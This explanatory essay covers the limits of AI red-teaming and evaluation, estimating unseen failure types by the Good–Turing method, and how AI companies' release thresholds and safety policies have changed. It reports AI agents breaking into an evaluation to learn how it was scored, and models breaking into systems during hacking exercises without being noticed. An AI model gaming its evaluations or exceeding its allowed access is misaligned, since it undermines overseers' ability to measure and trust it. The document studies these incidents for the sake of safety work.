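Even afterwards, it took work to establish what kind of failure had occurred. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hiding the answers more securely wouldn't stop agents that were looking for the scoring rules.

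Companies can also be slow to notice such incidents, as Anthropic was with the January break-in. The office of US Representative Casar complained to Anthropic that another break-in, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. It also complained that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

### Estimating the chance of something new

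It may seem impossible to measure what nobody has thought of, but statisticians have a way of estimating one part of it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. Suppose a red team sends a model 1,000 random probes and sorts the failures into types. Some types turn up many times, and 12 turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

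chance that the next probe reveals a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of probes = 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%

The estimate treats each of the 1,000 probes as if it had come last. A probe in that position would have revealed a new type of failure only if no other probe had found the same type, which is true of 12 of the 1,000. If the team had instead found 40 types and seen each at least five times, the estimate would be zero, and more probing of the same kind would mostly turn up failures the team already knew about.

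The estimate is uncertain. If five other types turned up exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 2.1%. Evaluators can also use the counts to forecast how many new types another 1,000 probes would reveal. The formula is the number of types seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. If two types turned up three times and none more often, that gives 12 − 5 + 2 = 9. The forecast soon becomes unreliable for more than about twice the original number of probes, so a red team can't use it to predict how many new types a billion conversations will reveal.

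Software testers have used this method for some years. In fuzzing, a program sends huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to a piece of software to see what breaks. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed in 2018 that testers treat fuzzing like a survey of species in a forest, counting each newly reached part of the code as a new species. When the inputs have almost stopped reaching new code, the chance that the next one will reveal a new bug is probably low.

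In 2021, Böhme and two colleagues reported that the usual estimates are much too low for many fuzzers, because these fuzzers learn as they go. They keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. A tester who relies on the estimates may therefore stop far too early. Human red-teamers and AI agents that attack models also learn as they go, so applying the simple formula to their results would probably produce estimates that are too low as well.

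In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech applied Good–Turing reasoning to facts in training data to help explain why language models make things up. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, they expect the model, before any further training, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Red teams could apply the method directly to failures, since they need to record only the type of each failure and how often it occurred.

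The estimate depends on how the evaluators define a type. If six of the 12 types seen once were the same trick in different languages, that trick would count as one type seen six times. The number of types seen once would then fall from 12 to six, and the estimate from 1.2% to 0.6%. The four real break-ins that Anthropic found could likewise count as four failures or as one failure that happened four times, because they all happened in evaluations that the same partner had built, with the same mistaken connection to the internet. A team should settle its definitions before it looks at the results, because otherwise it could lower the estimate just by merging types.

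A more serious limit is that the estimate covers only the kind of probing that produced it, which is also true of clean results. The 1.2% doesn't apply to a group of 1,200 agents or to a different route into the system. If Anthropic had calculated the estimate from millions of prompts sent through its normal product, it would have contained no information about the contractors.

Evaluators could reduce this problem by adding incidents from real use. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically, and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases or at least review the investigations. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Researchers could use a shared log to check whether new incidents mostly repeated old types or kept introducing new ones. They would have to allow for unnoticed incidents and for some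 companies looking harder than others.

The plain estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a new way of making a model swear counts as much as a new way of making it help with nerve gas. Counting severe types separately partly fixes this. If only one of the 12 types seen once was severe, the chance that the next probe reveals a new severe type is about 0.1%, but with so little data it could easily be several times higher. If none of the 12 was severe, the estimate is zero. Even if the team saw no severe failures at all, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which is far too high to be reassuring if the failure would be catastrophic.

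## What the release thresholds of AI companies assume

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though they can neither count catastrophes nor list every way one might happen. Most leading developers have published a safety framework to guide this decision, usually built around capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

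### How a threshold works

A developer might worry that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer can't measure how often that would happen, so it tests the model on laboratory problems and treats a high score as a sign that the model could give such help. It treats that ability as a sign of risk, because a model that can guide an amateur through the work would probably let more people succeed. It then decides which protections, such as filters and defences against theft, would make the risk acceptable.

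Once a developer has set a threshold and the protections it requires, staff can compare each new model's score with the threshold and check that the protections are in place, rather than estimate the model's risk from scratch. The developer has also made the hard judgement before it has a finished model that it would like to sell. But a release can follow every rule and still be too dangerous. For instance, the test may have missed a dangerous ability, or the protections may stop amateurs but not the people who actually attack.

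### Absolute triggers and comparative exceptions

A threshold is absolute if it depends only on what the model can do or how much risk remains, and comparative if it depends on what people could do without the model or with someone else's model. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collected the wording of the frameworks in force in October 2025. The table also includes the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework.

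| Framework | What the decision depends on | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model is "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous ability, or protections make the risk acceptable | Mostly absolute |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Users don't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe | Comparative |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model reaches High or Critical capability, but a rival's weaker safeguards can justify relaxing OpenAI's own | Absolute, with a comparative exception |
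| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model reaches a critical capability, but security can be lower if similar public models have weaker security | Absolute, with a comparative exception |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe scenario would not occur without this particular model | Comparative |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools | Comparative |

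Under Meta's wording, if two companies' models could each guide a terrorist through the same attack, neither would reach the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other model instead. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to release a model if the model was sufficiently far below every capability threshold, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the required protections in place. For the weapons threshold, these protections were called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and were meant to withstand misuse and theft by attackers other than states. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having passed that threshold.

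To show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic had to map the most likely and serious threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills to carry them out. It also had to test versions without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much further training and elicitation might improve the results. This is close to the inability argument, but it also required Anthropic to treat the model as having reached the threshold if it could not show otherwise.

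Even this version relied on comparisons. Anthropic assessed help with weapons by asking what people with no initial expertise, but with funding and up to a year to spend, could achieve with the model compared with the online resources of 2023. That baseline was fixed, but Anthropic judged its safeguards by whether attackers could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools", a baseline that would move as those tools improved.

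Anthropic made the larger change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, explains that the company had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

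For misuse, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This presumably means more likely than they would be without the model, though Anthropic doesn't say so, and that baseline depends on which other models exist. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

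Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to assess the absolute risk left after protections in its Risk Reports, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the company adds little to the industry's total. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on that small contribution, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must both approve the report. However, a finding of significant absolute risk no longer stops a release by itself.

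Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive made the same point about rivals "blazing ahead". Another reason, described by Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

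This incentive is a serious problem for any threshold that a company applies to itself. Results are most often ambiguous near a threshold, where the company also has the most to lose from an unfavourable reading.

Critics were angrier about the lost commitment to pause than about the wording. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the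 policy bound the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it would abandon under pressure, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing protections. They also worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk would draw far less public attention than a pause. Both points seem right. The old promise was weaker than it looked, but outsiders could tell when the company had broken it. It is harder for them to tell whether a "strong argument" is strong enough.

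Anthropic changed its commitment mostly because of what its rivals might do, a problem it would have faced even with perfect tests. The change therefore isn't good evidence that evaluations can't show that a system is safe enough.

### When a rival has weaker protections

Well before 2026, companies had begun to allow themselves to loosen their restrictions in response to competitors. Anthropic's original policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk. Anthropic said if it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

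OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind argues that some protections have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

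The companies' defence has some merit. If anyone can download an equally capable model, spending heavily to protect your own from theft may not make the world much safer. Williams and colleagues accept this intuition but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the threshold and had weaker protections, and that relaxing the company's own protections would add little risk.

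Each judgement is hard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold, even though it had far more access to that model than it would have to a competitor's. A rival may keep some protections secret, and others may not be visible in the model's behaviour. Errors are also likely to favour relaxation, because a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

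OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage less than it might seem to. If the least careful developer stops only half of dangerous requests, a company can keep such a promise by stopping 60%. GovAI's analysis describes this as a race to the bottom, in which one developer that weakens its safeguards lowers the standard for everyone. It also warns that standards can drift more slowly through repeated comparisons.

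Williams and colleagues compare the legal position to a case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but some courts would still hold all five mines liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk, installed protections and then weakened them might find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

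The exception makes most sense for protection against theft when the comparison is with an openly downloadable model, because outsiders can test that model and nobody can withdraw it. The exception makes much less sense when the comparison is with a rival's private system, or for accidents and loss of control, where a second unsafe model adds its own danger.

### What has to be true for a threshold to work

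A capability threshold assumes that tests can detect the ability it describes. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a sabotage report for the model anyway, which was sensible given this doubt.

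Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels at the lower threshold. The new Risk Reports cover some of the same material. Still, a company that moves a threshold just as its tests stop being able to rule out that a model has reached it should expect some suspicion, even if the new threshold is better designed.

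In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques to draw out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

*The margin has to cover progress between tests.* Anthropic originally required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It dropped the buffer in October 2024 because evaluation researchers couldn't confidently predict how large it should be. It also began requiring full assessments every six months, or after effective compute had grown fourfold, instead of every three months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

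In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about six months and a fourfold margin a little under five. If progress runs twice as fast, so that a year brings two years' growth, the sixfold margin lasts about three months and the fourfold margin about ten weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis reported by AP (2026). A fixed interval between tests may therefore need a much wider margin than it did in 2024.

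Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no numerical buffer. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which helps with sudden jumps in capability. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its own staff poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed.

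*The developer has to know roughly who the attackers are and how many there are.* Version 2.2 did not require ASL-3 security to stop some thieves, including sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. This was partly because Anthropic expected the weapons risk to come from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and thought the few employees able to steal one made little difference. That could be right about theft, but an insider may not need to steal anything, since the contractors worked for months without bioweapon filters.

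*The listed dangers have to include the important ones.* Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking and only promised ongoing assessment. Version 3.0 removed its references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic considered these unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it had in mind. Mowshowitz understands that argument but thinks the company needs to deal with hacking in practice. The 2026 incidents support his view, since the real break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during hacking exercises. OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold and has applied stronger safeguards because of it.

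*The protections have to work as well as the developer thinks.* In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This commitment only compares the filters with an earlier product, so it doesn't set a level of risk. It also doesn't cover filters that somebody has switched off.

Anthropic also set a comparative goal for testing the filters. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. This is progress, because a failed attack is more informative when the attacker is stronger. But outperforming bounty hunters doesn't show that the method would outperform a government,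 the kind of attacker Anthropic eventually wants to prepare for.

*The thresholds assume that someone has decided how much risk is tolerable.* In version 2.2, Anthropic promised "acceptable levels" of risk without giving a figure. For weapons, it said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and kept a confidential list of worrying abilities instead. Version 3.4 replaces "acceptable" with "strong argument" and "significantly more likely", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

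### What "significantly more likely" could allow

One can work backwards from Anthropic's standard for known weapons to a yearly probability of catastrophe. Nobody has reliable figures for the inputs, so the following assumptions are only illustrative.

- *Attempts:* ten small groups with basic technical training make a serious attempt each year.
- *Chance of success:* without advanced AI, each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people or more.
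- *Meaning of "significantly":* an increase of up to 20% doesn't count.
- *Behaviour:* AI doesn't change the number of attempts or the number of deaths.

Without advanced AI, the yearly probability is about 10 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 1,000. A 20% increase adds 1 in 5,000. An unprotected model that made each attempt five times as likely to succeed would add 4 in 1,000, so protections would have to prevent 95% of that increase to meet the standard.

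The result changes enormously with the first two assumptions.

| Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds without AI | Yearly risk the standard lets a model add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

The same sentence in a policy could permit any of these risks, which differ by a factor of 10,000, and developers could follow it without knowing which row they are in. The historical record doesn't settle which row applies either. No small group has killed a million people with a chemical or biological weapon in the past 30 years, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with up to one such attack every ten years. The record therefore doesn't quite rule out even the last row, although other evidence makes that risk seem far too high.

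A comparative standard also permits the largest absolute increase in risk where attacks are already most common. If the limit were instead on added yearly risk, developers would have to keep the percentage increase smaller as the baseline rose.

### Limits expressed as numbers

Regulators of other dangerous activities set numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people be considered intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. In the middle row of the table, the allowed probability is the same, but the catastrophe would kill at least 20,000 times as many people. If the tolerable probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be one in 100 million a year.

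That extrapolation goes far beyond the accidents the regulator had in mind, and a society might accept more risk from a technology with very large benefits. But stating a number would at least make people argue about those benefits openly. Testing alone couldn't establish a figure as low as one in 100 million, so a developer would also need a very strong argument that there are few attackers or that the model can't help them.

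A numerical limit would be more practical for designing a threshold than for judging each model. A regulator could set the tolerable yearly risk, publish its assumptions about attackers, and calculate how well the protections must work. Developers would then test their protections against that figure. If the police later learned that attempts were ten times as common as assumed, everyone could see how much stricter the requirement needed to be.

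Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk and to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But the tiers are mainly levels of capability, so a developer can measure whether a model has reached one without measuring the probability of harm. The Code also relaxes some requirements, such as using independent outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. This avoids unnecessary work on small updates but, like the GAMAB rule for railways, relies on an earlier judgement that the reference was safe enough.

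It is less clear whether European developers may relax protections because a rival has done so. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to guard against theft, but is ambiguous about other protections.

In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Almost none of the frameworks set a quantitative limit on tolerable risk, and an unwritten limit can't constrain a company much. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. These scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave.

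### A threshold that Anthropic has crossed

The automated-research threshold is the best recent example of a threshold in use. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic also crosses it if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

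In the policy's example of "twice" the progress, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. The combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress in one would be 81-fold. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort may not produce twice the progress. Anthropic also decided in July that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The threshold is therefore meant to warn of runaway acceleration, not to measure how much work AI does.

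Even the people with the best data found the threshold hard to apply. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's public August figures put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. In the policy's example, a factor of two means 81-fold progress in a year and 1.97 would mean about 76-fold, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR found a crossing plausible.

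On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns a trend.

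Acting on a forecast is sensible here because benchmark trends show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted METR's account of its predictions for future models and doesn't say in the filing which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

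Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to plans including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and systematic alignment assessments. If a model itself crosses the threshold and Anthropic heavily redacts the public Risk Report, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version. These commitments don't necessarily require the company to stop development. It has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if either it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or every competitor with one can already make that argument. So two companies with equally dangerous models could have different duties, depending on what their rivals were doing.

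On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The plans attached to the research threshold didn't call for such a pause. But in April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy making clear that it could pause whenever it thought it should.
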